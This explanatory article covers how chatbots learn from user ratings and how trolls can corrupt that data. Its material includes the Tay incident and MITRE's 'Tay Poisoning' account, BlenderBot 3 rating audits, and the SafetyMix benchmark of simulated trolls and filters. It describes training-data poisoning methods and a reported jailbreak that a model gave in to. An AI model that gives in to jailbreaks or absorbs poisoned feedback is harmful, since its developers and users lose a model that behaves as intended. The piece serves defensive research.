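# Learning from thumbs-down ratings when some users are trolls

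## How a chatbot learns from its users, and how that can be abused

Learning from user feedback means improving a chatbot after its release using its users' reactions. Many public chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. A user types a message (the prompt), the model answers, and the user may press a button. The developer stores the conversation with the rating and later trains a new version of the model on many such records. Users then rate the new version's answers, and the process repeats.

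In this arrangement, a rating does not affect the conversation in which the user gives it. Weeks or months may pass before the developer uses it in training. Most defences against bad ratings are applied during that time, when the developer can inspect the ratings, discard some and give others more weight.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what people type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, and users who have opted out can still send a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, when a user presses either button in the chatbot Claude, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Anthropic unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy,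 but it makes it harder for a developer to judge whether a rater is honest by looking at what else the same person has rated.

Developers' older way of getting ratings is crowdworker annotation, meaning ratings by paid, screened workers. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Meta, explains that a company might want to go beyond this because paid annotation is expensive and the pool of workers can be small. Organic feedback, meaning the unpaid ratings that ordinary users give during normal use, comes from the people the product is for, about the things they ask, and keeps arriving for as long as the chatbot runs. But nobody has screened these raters. Some are helpers, who rate in good faith and mostly correctly. Others rate without much attention, and some are trolls, whose ratings or messages are deliberately misleading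 or abusive.

### From a rating to a changed model

A language model is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns some probability to every response *y* that it could produce. It does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

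The software answers a user by drawing a response from this distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different days.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make some responses (positive examples) more likely and others (negative examples) less likely. Answers with a thumbs-up are obvious candidates for positive examples, and answers with a flag (a thumbs-down, sometimes with a reason picked from a menu) for negative ones.

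Training on negative examples is harder than training on positive ones. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so raising the probability of a good answer lowers the rest, which is usually harmless. When training lowers the probability of a bad answer, other answers must become more likely, but the user's flag doesn't indicate which ones should. A user who flags a rude reply rules out only one of billions of possible replies, and the replacement could be a polite answer, a refusal or gibberish.

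A developer can fine-tune on the rated answers directly, or can put a reward model in between. A reward model is a separate model trained on ratings to predict whether a response is good or bad. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score, so the developer can use it to score answers that no user ever rated, including fresh ones that the chatbot produces during training. The obvious plan is then to train the chatbot towards high scores. Taken alone this tends to go wrong, because the scores are only predictions and training will find odd responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the chatbot, and penalise the chatbot for straying from it. In a common version, training maximises

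average score − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the distance is the average of log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] over the responses the chatbot now gives, and p_ref is the reference model's probability. A large β keeps the chatbot close to where it started. A small β lets the scores pull it further.

Neither the reward model nor the reference model protects against dishonest raters. If trolls supply much of the data, the reward model learns to predict the trolls' opinions. The reference model limits how much training can change the chatbot, but the limit is the same whether the ratings come from honest users or trolls.

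It also matters what question the rater was answering. A thumbs-down is a judgement of a single answer. Much of the research on training from human feedback instead uses preferences between pairs, where a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. The standard model of such choices gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that the rater prefers answer A to answer B at

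1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so anything that affects both answers equally cancels out. Suppose a user asks whether the next train will reach the airport by six, and it will not. A correct answer may well earn a thumbs-down because the user dislikes the news. In a comparison, both answers would carry the same bad news, and the rater could still prefer the one that also suggested a taxi. The buttons, however, produce single ratings, which combine the user's mood, the difficulty of the question and the quality of the answer into one bit. To turn a thumbs-down into a comparison, the developer needs a second answer to the same prompt and a reason to think it is better.

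### Tay, March 2016

The best-known case of users turning a learning chatbot against its maker is Microsoft's Tay, which predates most of these methods. The published accounts of it concern messages rather than ratings. Microsoft released Tay, which imitated how an American teenager talks, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on Wednesday, 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline on Thursday and on Friday published *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology by its head of research, Peter Lee.

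Microsoft explained briefly that within the first 24 hours, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", as quoted in The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). In Friday's apology, quoted by CNN, the company wrote that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The Washington Post noted that Lee did not specify what the oversight was.

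Two statements from the day before the apology suggest different explanations for Tay's behavior. In the one that Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune*, Microsoft called Tay a machine learning project and added, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," which sounds like a fault in learning. The other, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed a coordinated effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which could describe a trick that involved no learning.

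Users found that if they told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever they typed next. The Washington Post, drawing on reporting by Business Insider, attributed many of the worst tweets to this feature, but not all of them. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied, without being told what to say, that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Microsoft had described Tay's original data as "modeled, cleaned and filtered", but CNN observed that the same cleaning did not seem to apply to what Tay picked up from users afterwards.

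At least three mechanisms would fit these reports. Tay may have echoed text on command. It may have stored phrases from its conversations and reused them with other people, without any change to the underlying model. Or Microsoft's software may have retrained the model on the conversations as they came in. Echoing cannot explain the Gervais reply, but either of the other two could. The reply may also have had nothing to do with the attack, since a model built from public internet text can produce a sentence like that without learning it from users.

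MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has adopted the training explanation in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry is titled "Tay Poisoning", where poisoning means supplying training data in order to plant a chosen behaviour in a model. According to MITRE, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, the attackers skewed that data through the "repeat after me" function, and Tay then produced abuse in conversations with innocent users. There is some reason to take this account seriously, because MITRE lists Microsoft as the reporter of the incident and the catalogue grew out of a joint project of the two organisations. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which announced that project, promised a set of attacks that both had vetted. But the Tay entry cites only the 2016 apology, a magazine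 article and two incident databases, none of which is a technical account from inside Microsoft. The company has never published the mechanism, so we can safely say that users got Tay to post abuse by talking to it, but not that their abuse changed its weights.

Microsoft contrasted Tay with XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014. Lee said the company had hoped Tay would repeat XiaoIce's success, and CNN reported that XiaoIce worked in a similar way and had 40 million users "without issue". The contrast suggests that good behaviour among one group of users is poor evidence of how another group will behave, particularly if some of them are organised. It doesn't show that the technology was sound and Twitter's users were the problem, because the two products differed in language, country and platform, and Microsoft did not publish what filters each one had. Lee concluded that such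 systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", and that the challenge was as much social as technical.

### What users say and how they judge

Tay's attackers influenced the chatbot through the messages they sent it. A rating system gives attackers another way to influence a chatbot, through the ratings they give its replies. A defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against the other.

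An attacker who controls messages can supply any text, but a developer can inspect that text and filter it for abusive language before training on it. An attacker who controls ratings supplies only one bit at a time, about an answer that the model wrote. This gives the attacker much less power, but it also leaves the developer much less to inspect. A false thumbs-down on a good answer looks exactly like an honest thumbs-down on a bad one. To tell them apart, the developer has to look at the answer itself, at how other people rated similar answers, or at the rest of that user's ratings.

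A model that trains on both users' messages and their ratings can be attacked through either, and one person can use both together. Ju and colleagues allowed for this in a benchmark where each simulated user writes messages and labels them as safe or unsafe. Their ordinary troll writes ordinary messages and gives most of them the wrong label. Their "master troll" also mislabels, but writes messages that are hard for a classifier to judge. Their "gaslight troll" writes only unsafe messages and labels them all safe.

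Bad messages are common enough to worry about. In a sample of conversations from BlenderBot 3, the chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality and 42% of those, or about 13% of all the messages, to be rude or inappropriate. This isn't the share of dishonest ratings, because users can be rude to a chatbot and still flag its bad answers accurately, or be polite and rate its answers dishonestly.

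### Sparse, noisy and adversarial

Ratings have three defects as training data. They are sparse, because most users never press a button, and those who do may be unusually annoyed or keen, which could skew the sample. They are noisy, because people misread answers, press the wrong button, or reject correct answers they did not want to hear. They are also adversarial, because some users deliberately give false ratings.

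Deliberate errors deserve separate treatment because collecting more data does not remove their effect. If careless users make mistakes at random, those mistakes tend to cancel out once there are enough ratings, but trolls consistently err in the same direction. In small experiments with simulated users, Ju and colleagues trained a classifier of 128 million parameters, tiny by present standards, to recognise unsafe messages from about 200 labelled examples. When all the labels came from helpers, its error rate on clean test messages was 4%. The error rate rose to 16% when half the data came from "lazy" users whose labels were 80% noise. It reached 31% when that half came instead from trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, although six in ten labels across the whole training set were still correct. Part of the gap between 16% and 31% arises because random labels are often right by chance,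 so the lazy users gave fewer wrong labels than the trolls.

These defects largely determine the order of the work. A developer first has to measure how often the ratings are right, and the richest public evidence on that comes from BlenderBot 3. The next step is denoising, the removal or correction of ratings that are probably wrong, which raises the question of whom to trust and how much any one account should count. The developer also needs separate defenses against careful users with a specific aim, especially where the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Only after these steps does it make sense to use a reward model to extend the remaining ratings to unrated conversations, and to train the chatbot to avoid its bad answers without damaging the good ones. Finally, the developer has to check the result before release, even if every troll is gone, because sincere ratings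 can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

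## Collecting ratings and measuring how often they are right

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public on 5 August 2022. The chatbot ran on a language model with 175 billion parameters, could search the internet, and was meant more for conversation than for work. It is weak by the standards of 2026, but Meta published the conversations and ratings of users who agreed to share them, and paid crowdworkers to check a sample. The data can therefore be used to estimate how often the public's ratings are right.

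*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat site open to adults in the United States who accepted terms allowing Meta to release their conversations for research. Users could untick a box on the chat page if they did not want to share their conversation in anonymised form. A like took one press of a button, while a flag opened a menu of reasons: "off topic or ignoring me", "nonsensical or incorrect", "rude or inappropriate", "spam or ads", and "other". The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, so a flag took more effort than a like and interrupted the chat for longer.

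Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed the 227,637 shared conversations up to 17 November 2022, which included about 2.8 million messages from the bot. About 31% of users rated at least one message, and 19% of conversations contained a rating. Users liked roughly 2% of the bot's messages and flagged roughly 2%. (The paper's counts, table and text give different figures for likes, ranging from 1.9% to 2.6%.) Xu and colleagues put the full public release at over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

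Ratings can be even scarcer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google between March and May 2025. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. BlenderBot's rate was probably higher largely because its visitors had come to try out a new bot and saw a banner saying that feedback could improve it, whereas Google's developers had work to finish.

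### The audit

To check the ratings, Xu and colleagues showed sampled messages to crowdworkers who had passed an onboarding task. Three crowdworkers judged each message good or bad, and the majority decided.

| What the user did | Bot messages | Messages audited | Crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no rating | 2,637,942 | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Liked it | 51,338 | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| Flagged it as off topic | 21,584 | 1,495 | 38.4% |
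| Flagged it as inappropriate | 2,272 | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Flagged it as nonsensical | 26,747 | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Flagged it for another reason | 5,195 | 1,390 | 70.5% |

The paper does not report the precision of flags (the share of flagged messages that were bad) or their recall (the share of all bad messages that users flagged), but the counts in the table are enough to calculate both. The calculation below takes the crowdworkers' majority as correct for now.

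Users flagged 55,798 messages in all. Multiplying each row's count by its share of good messages and adding the results gives about 27,200 flagged messages (49%) that the crowdworkers would have judged good, so the precision of a flag was about 51%.

For recall, the bad messages have to be added up across every row. About 28,600 of them drew a flag. Another 5,300 or so drew a like, and about 461,600 drew no rating at all. The total is about 495,500, so

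recall = 28,600 / 495,500 ≈ 6%

A developer who trained against every flagged message would penalize a good answer about half the time and would miss 94% of the bad answers.

Flags are still informative. About 18% of the bot's messages were bad, but 51% of the flagged ones were. Users flagged 5.8% of the bad messages and 1.2% of the good ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. Likes are a much weaker signal. Crowdworkers agreed with nine in ten of them, but a user who liked messages at random would have been right 82% of the time. Users liked about 2% of the good messages and 1% of the bad ones. Agreement rates like those in the table mean little unless they are compared with the quality of the messages nobody rated.

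How often crowdworkers agreed with a flag also varied with the reason the user picked from the menu. They agreed with 62% of off-topic flags but only 30% of those marked "other", so a developer could reasonably give the two different weights.

Users left 461,600 bad messages unrated, the largest number in the calculation. Treating unflagged messages as approved would label all of these as good in the training data. A missing rating is weak evidence either way, since 82.5% of unrated messages were good, compared with 82.0% of all messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a study of training on logged conversations, found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages and attributes this to people often leaving once they have what they came for. People who give up in annoyance also leave, so the logs can't be used to tell them apart from satisfied users.

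### How far to trust the crowdworkers

So far we have treated the crowdworkers' majority vote as the correct answer. It is at best a reasonable second opinion, and the result depends a good deal on how we combine the three votes.

Shuster and colleagues had run an earlier audit on a smaller version of BlenderBot 3, with 3 billion parameters. They counted a message as bad if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, and by that rule the crowdworkers agreed with 79% of flags and 70% of likes. The later audit used majority voting, and the figures were about 51% and 90%. Flags therefore looked more reliable than likes in the earlier audit but much less reliable in the later one. The model and the users also differed between the two, so the voting rule may not explain the whole change, but it could easily explain much of it. Suppose each crowdworker has an independent 40% chance of disliking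 a mediocre message. At least one of the three will dislike it 78% of the time, but a majority will only 35% of the time. Many chatbot messages are mediocre in this way, and there may be no firm answer to whether a flag on one of them is right.

Careless mistakes by crowdworkers would barely change the measured precision of flags, but they would make recall look lower than it is. If the majority verdict were wrong at random for one message in ten, correcting for this would leave precision at about 51%. Flagged messages are split almost evenly between good and bad, so errors in the two directions nearly cancel. Recall would rise from 6% to about 10%, because many of the unrated messages judged "bad" would actually be good. The exact recall is therefore uncertain, but the crowdworkers would have to be very inaccurate to overturn the finding that users left most bad messages unflagged.

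Systematic errors are harder to correct for. A crowdworker reads somebody else's conversation and has to guess what that person wanted. If a user asks for the name of a half-remembered song and the bot offers a real song that fits the description, the crowdworker will probably approve, while the user flags it because they know it is the wrong song. The menu also put "nonsensical" and "incorrect" under one heading. A crowdworker can easily spot nonsense, but to spot a false statement they must know the subject or look it up. Some of the 53% of "nonsensical" messages that crowdworkers called good may have been fluent mistakes that the user was better placed to catch, in which case flags were more accurate than the audit suggests.

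BlenderBot's safety system may also have distorted the ratings, though probably not by much. When it detected a risky message from either side, it made the bot change the subject, which a user might reasonably flag as off topic. If this effect were large, off-topic flags should have made up a larger share of all flags in abusive conversations, where the system stepped in most. Their share was about 38% both there and elsewhere.

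### Abusive users and their ratings

Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if BlenderBot's safety classifier marked more than 5% of its messages as unsafe, and standard otherwise. The average conversation has 23 messages, so two marked messages are enough to make it adversarial. By this definition, 26% of the conversations were adversarial, although every user had agreed not to provoke the bot into offensive statements, according to Meta AI's launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Xu and colleagues concede that the cutoff is fairly arbitrary. The share rises to 42% with a 2% cutoff and to 47% with a 1% cutoff.

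People wrote much worse messages in adversarial conversations than in standard ones. Crowdworkers judged 45.5% of them good, compared with 75.4% in standard conversations, and 23% inappropriate, compared with about 5%. The quality of the bot's messages declined less, with the share of good messages falling from 85.5% to 77.2% and the share of inappropriate ones rising from 0.6% to 2.4%.

Flags from these adversarial conversations were less informative than flags from standard ones, but they kept most of their value. Crowdworkers judged about 45% of the flagged messages good in adversarial conversations and 50% in standard ones. These averages, again calculated from the paper's tables, weight the menu reasons by how often users chose them. The abusive users' flags were right slightly more often, but partly because the bot gave them more bad messages to flag. A flagged message was 3.3 times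 as likely to be bad as an unrated one in standard conversations, and 2.4 times as likely in adversarial ones.

Likes were less reliable. In standard conversations, crowdworkers judged 8% of liked messages bad, compared with 15% of unrated messages. In adversarial conversations, they judged 19% of liked messages and 23% of unrated messages bad, so a like there was only slightly better evidence of a good message than no rating.

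These results make sense if most abusive users were amusing themselves and not trying to corrupt the training data. Xu and colleagues likewise concluded that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations was probably genuine. Throwing out every rating from anyone who swears at the bot would therefore lose usable flags.

However, the comparison misses an important group, polite trolls. The classifier sorted conversations by their language, not by how people rated, so it would class a polite troll's conversations as standard, and the audit would average the troll's ratings with everyone else's. Xu and colleagues looked for such people in a separate step, before they trained a reward model.

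### Who turns up, and why

Developers partly determine the mix of users. Before the launch, Meta bought a small number of advertisements to bring people to the site. Shuster and colleagues report that users in this early trial liked 4.0% of the messages from the 175-billion-parameter model and flagged 3.0%. After the launch, both figures were closer to 2%. Xu and colleagues recall that the visitors who came through advertisements were much less adversarial than later ones, and that many conversations turned to divisive politics, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive after the press and social media took notice.

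Meta AI counted 70,000 conversations by 8 August, three days after the launch. Nobody has published how many of those are among the 227,637 that Xu and colleagues analysed over fifteen weeks, but people who came because of the headlines may well have produced a large part of the data. The two groups arrived at different times and for different reasons, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it should still make a developer wary of assuming that launch-week ratings represent the people who will use the product a year later.

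The design of the page could also influence who rates and when. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) had 40 people each talk to BlenderBot 3 for 10 to 20 minutes, then interviewed them. The half who saw a simple abstract face beside the chat rated the bot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5 on average, against 2.5 for the others. This was the only clearly statistically significant difference between the groups. Several participants found that rating a message pulled them out of the conversation.

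Behrooz and colleagues concluded from this that the more absorbing a conversation is, the less likely the user may be to stop and rate it. If that is right, ratings come disproportionately from conversations that have already gone wrong, and a better bot would collect fewer ratings. Their data don't settle the question. Participants who saw the face found the bot more engaging but also said they were more willing to give feedback (4.1 against 3.6), and with 20 people in each group, that difference could be chance.

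Better tools may raise the quality of feedback as well as its quantity. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability affects accuracy most directly, because people who cannot check an answer cannot rate it reliably. The researchers then built a chat interface with six aids to address these barriers. Twenty people tried both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave better and more frequent feedback with the aids. The participants were study volunteers, so the result gives little idea of how trolls would use the same tools.

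A more drastic approach is to change what the user is there to do. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) put their chatbots inside LIGHT, a free text game set in a fantasy world. Each player took a role, such as a thief or a queen, and talked to a character run by the model. A second model gave each of the player's lines a number of stars for how well it suited the role, and the stars counted towards badges and a place on a leaderboard. More than 13,000 people played. Their lines cost about a fifth as much as crowdworkers' lines, with the money spent on advertising the game, and 84% of the conversations scored above the minimum for a finished round. Xu and colleagues, who later deployed BlenderBot, credited the role-play and the scoring with the good behaviour of most LIGHT players. That is plausible, but nobody assigned the same people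 to both systems. The game also affected what players talked about. Compared with crowdworkers playing the same roles, they used "stab" 8.5 times as often and "hug" 3.7 times as often, and talked less about farming.

LIGHT had no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers recorded whether players who finished a round went on to another. Every player supplies this signal, but it measures enjoyment more than quality. Players were about three percentage points less likely to continue after talking to a model with 622 million parameters than to one with 90 million. The larger model contradicted itself and wandered off topic less often, but crowdworkers found it repetitive or boring more than twice as often. Offering players more choices at the end of a round also raised the continuation rate by about three points, with no change to the model. A developer who compared ratings from before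 and after a redesign could easily mistake the effect of the new page for an effect of the new model.

### Feedback in what users write

Since so few people press the rating buttons, researchers have looked for feedback in what users type next. A message such as "that's wrong, try again" is a negative rating of the previous answer. At Google, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of each follow-up prompt. It detected clear positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and nearly all of it was negative. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels and 69% of the positive ones.

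In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied written feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who had free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs, and mostly contains everyday tasks. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models, and has more trick questions and odd requests. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, distinguishing praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

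In the longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, almost all of it negative. Sharma and colleagues quote a much lower figure from another project, WildFeedback, which found feedback in under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because WildFeedback counted whole conversations and detected feedback automatically, while Liu and colleagues read every message and took their LMSYS conversations from a set that earlier researchers had already labelled for feedback. The true rate in ordinary use is presumably somewhere between the two.

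Written feedback is more plentiful than thumbs, but developers have to find it in the logs. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to do this at scale. On conversations they had labelled by hand, the model found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. It was worse at recognising praise, with about one in four of its "positive" labels correct. These detection errors add to any errors the users made.

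Training on this feedback gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Mistral improved on both tests when trained on feedback from WildChat. Vicuna, when trained on feedback from LMSYS, stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench.

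The researchers also tried to use the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers that users had criticised, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint, and trained the small models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its score on WildBench from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Selecting conversations by their complaints did not help on WildBench either, since both models did at least as well when trained on rewritten answers from randomly chosen conversations.

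In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample, according to an automatic toxicity score. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality, scoring 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for random requests, though in WildChat they were slightly better than average. These averages are unreliable because the detector mislabelled so much of the praise. But the researchers also read examples and found that many of the praised LMSYS exchanges were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In one conversation they reproduce, the model gives in and the user congratulates it.

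That user got the answer they had asked for and praised it sincerely. But a developer who trained on that answer as a positive example would teach the model to give in again.

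## Finding trolls by their record across many ratings

Trolls give false ratings on purpose, but a single thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user meant it. Ten ratings from the same account are easier to judge, because somebody who lies about one answer will probably lie about others. In 2022, Ju and colleagues built filters based on this idea and tested them on a benchmark called SafetyMix, where they knew which labels were false.

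SafetyMix simplifies the problem by having simulated users label short messages as safe or unsafe, whereas real users rate a chatbot's answers. A classifier trained on those labels is then tested on how well it recognises unsafe messages in a clean test set. Any filter runs after the labelling and before the training, as it would with real ratings.

### The simulated trolls

The messages come from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers wrote for an earlier project, about 10% of them unsafe. Half are ordinary, and half are messages the crowdworkers tried to make hard for a classifier, such as insults without swear words. Each training set held 200 messages, with another 24 for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Each simulated user received about ten messages, so there were roughly twenty users, half of them trolls. Ju and colleagues kept the sets this small because the task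 would otherwise have been too easy.

Two probabilities describe how each type of user labels messages: the chance of marking a safe message unsafe and the chance of marking an unsafe message safe.

| User | Messages | Marks safe as unsafe | Marks unsafe as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Label-flipping troll | Ordinary | 80% | 80% |
| Master troll | Hard | 80% | 80% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 40% | 40% |
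| Always-safe troll | Both kinds | 0% | 100% |
| Always-unsafe troll | Both kinds | 100% | 0% |
| Gaslight troll | Hard, unsafe only | Writes none | 100% |

Half of the lazy troll's random labels are right by luck, hence 40% and not 80%.

With no filter, label-flippers raise the classifier's error rate from 4% to 31%. Each figure is the average of the error rate on safe messages and the error rate on unsafe ones, so a classifier that labeled every message safe would have a 50% error rate, even though 900 of the 1,000 test messages are safe. In a separate run without helpers, where every user flipped half of their labels, the error rate reached about 50%.

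To set a target, the researchers also trained on data after an "oracle", a filter with access to the true answers, had removed the trolls' contribution. The error rate with label-flippers was then 8%, still above the original 4% because there was less data to learn from.

### Filtering one message at a time

To decide whether a label is false, a filter needs a second opinion on the message. Ju and colleagues got one from the data itself, through cross-validation:

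1. Split the training messages into *k* parts, called folds. The code that Ju and colleagues published uses three.
2. For each fold, train a classifier on the other folds and use it to predict the labels in the fold it has not seen.
3. Compare the predictions with the users' labels. Where they differ, either flip the label or remove the message.
4. Train a classifier on the corrected data, use it to correct the 24 validation messages in the same way, and then train the final classifier.

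The classifier must be trained without the fold it checks, because otherwise it could memorise the false labels there. Its training data still includes other false labels, some by the same trolls, so its predictions are only moderately good.

Against trolls who flip labels, flipping the suspicious labels reduced the error rate from 31% to 23%, and removing them reduced it to 19%. Removal works better because the classifier often rejects honest labels by mistake, and removing an honest label only loses a good example, while flipping it adds a bad one.

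Soft bootstrapping, a method from 2014 that the researchers included for comparison, removes nothing. During training it replaces each label with a blend:

target = β × (user's label) + (1 − β) × (classifier's current prediction)

Suppose a user marks a message unsafe, which counts as 1, and the classifier puts the probability of "unsafe" at 0.3. With β = 0.8, the target becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The user's label still has the most weight, but it changes the classifier less than a target of 1 would. Against label-flippers, this method gave an error rate of 24%.

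### Using the whole record

Suppose the classifier is right about 70% of messages. A helper's labels are all correct, so it will disagree with 30% of them, compared with 62% of a label-flipping troll's. Any one label from the troll is therefore only about twice as likely to conflict with the classifier as one from the helper. But if each user has labelled ten messages, and the classifier's mistakes are independent, it will disagree with at least five labels for 87% of trolls and only 15% of helpers.

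Per-user removal calculates the fraction of each user's labels that disagree with the cross-validated predictions, and deletes everything the user contributed if that fraction exceeds a threshold θ. When it removes a part-time troll, it also discards the fifth of their labels that are correct here. It doesn't remove the false labels of a troll who stays just under the threshold.

To deal with the second problem, the combined method first removes the users with the worst records, possibly with a more lenient threshold, and then applies per-example removal to the remaining users.

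The third user-based method, Soft PURR (per-user robust removal), never bans anyone outright. It gives each message *x* a score:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the same user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability that the cross-validated classifier assigns to the label the user chose. If the user marked the message unsafe and the classifier assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.6, then f(x) = 0.6. The function g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The method removes every message whose score falls below a threshold, and the researchers tuned both the threshold and α.

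Suppose α = 0.5 and two users give the same label to a message with f = 0.6. If the first user's other labels average 0.15, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.375. If the second user's average 0.85, the score is 0.725. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would discard the first user's label and keep the second's.

With α = 1, this formula ignores the user's record and reduces to the per-example method, but the paper's text says this happens at α = 0. The slip probably comes from a second version of the formula. Shuster and colleagues describe Soft PURR as the message's own score plus α times the sum of the user's other scores, and in that version α = 0 does remove the record. The second version could also let a prolific troll pass by rating a lot, because a sum of positive scores grows with every rating. The average in the first formula prevents this.

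### What the filters achieved

The table gives the final classifier's error rate for every combination of filter and troll.

| Filter | Helpers only | Label-flipping | Master | Always-safe | Always-unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Per-example flipping | 6% | 23% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
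| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 28% | 16% | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Oracle | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The combined method was best or tied for best against every type of troll except the gaslight troll. Against label-flippers it reached 12%, compared with 19% for per-example removal and 8% for the oracle. Per-user removal alone did worse than per-example removal, so a user's record helps mainly when it is combined with judging each message. Each figure is an average of ten runs, or five for soft bootstrapping and Soft PURR. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so differences of a point or two should not count for much.

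When all users were honest, filtering raised the error rate only slightly, from 4% to 5% with the combined method and to 6% at worst, because the filters threw out or flipped some correct labels. Soft PURR and soft bootstrapping did not measurably increase it.

The filters are worse at picking out troll data than you might expect from these error rates. Ju and colleagues also report each filter's precision (the share of the removed data that was troll data) and recall (the share of the troll data that was removed). The figures make sense if "troll data" means falsely labelled messages. Against label-flippers, about 80 of the 200 training labels are false, and we can use that count to estimate what each filter left in the training data.

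| Filter | Precision / recall | Messages removed | False labels left | False share of what is left | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 80 | 40% | 31% |
| Per-example flipping | 57% / 68% | 0 | 67 | 33% | 23% |
| Per-example removal | 57% / 68% | 95 | 26 | 24% | 19% |
| Per-user removal | 67% / 69% | 82 | 25 | 21% | 23% |
| Combined | 54% / 83% | 123 | 14 | 18% | 12% |
| Soft PURR | 52% / 95% | 146 | 4 | 7% | 15% |

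The combined method discarded 123 messages to remove 66 false labels, so nearly half of the discarded messages had honest labels. Soft PURR left the cleanest data but only 54 messages, which may be why its final classifier was slightly worse. Ju and colleagues remark that Soft PURR tends to remove fewer examples than the other methods, but it did so only against the always-safe, always-unsafe and gaslight trolls. Against the other three types, it removed the most. Losing half the ratings would be a smaller problem for a developer with a hundred thousand than for one with 200.

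Per-user removal does not fit the pattern. It left more data than per-example removal, and slightly cleaner data, but produced a worse classifier, probably because the false labels it misses are more damaging. Per-example removal catches the blatant false labels and leaves those on messages that are hard to judge anyway. When per-user removal misses a troll, all of that troll's false labels stay in the data, including the blatant ones.

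### The gaslight troll

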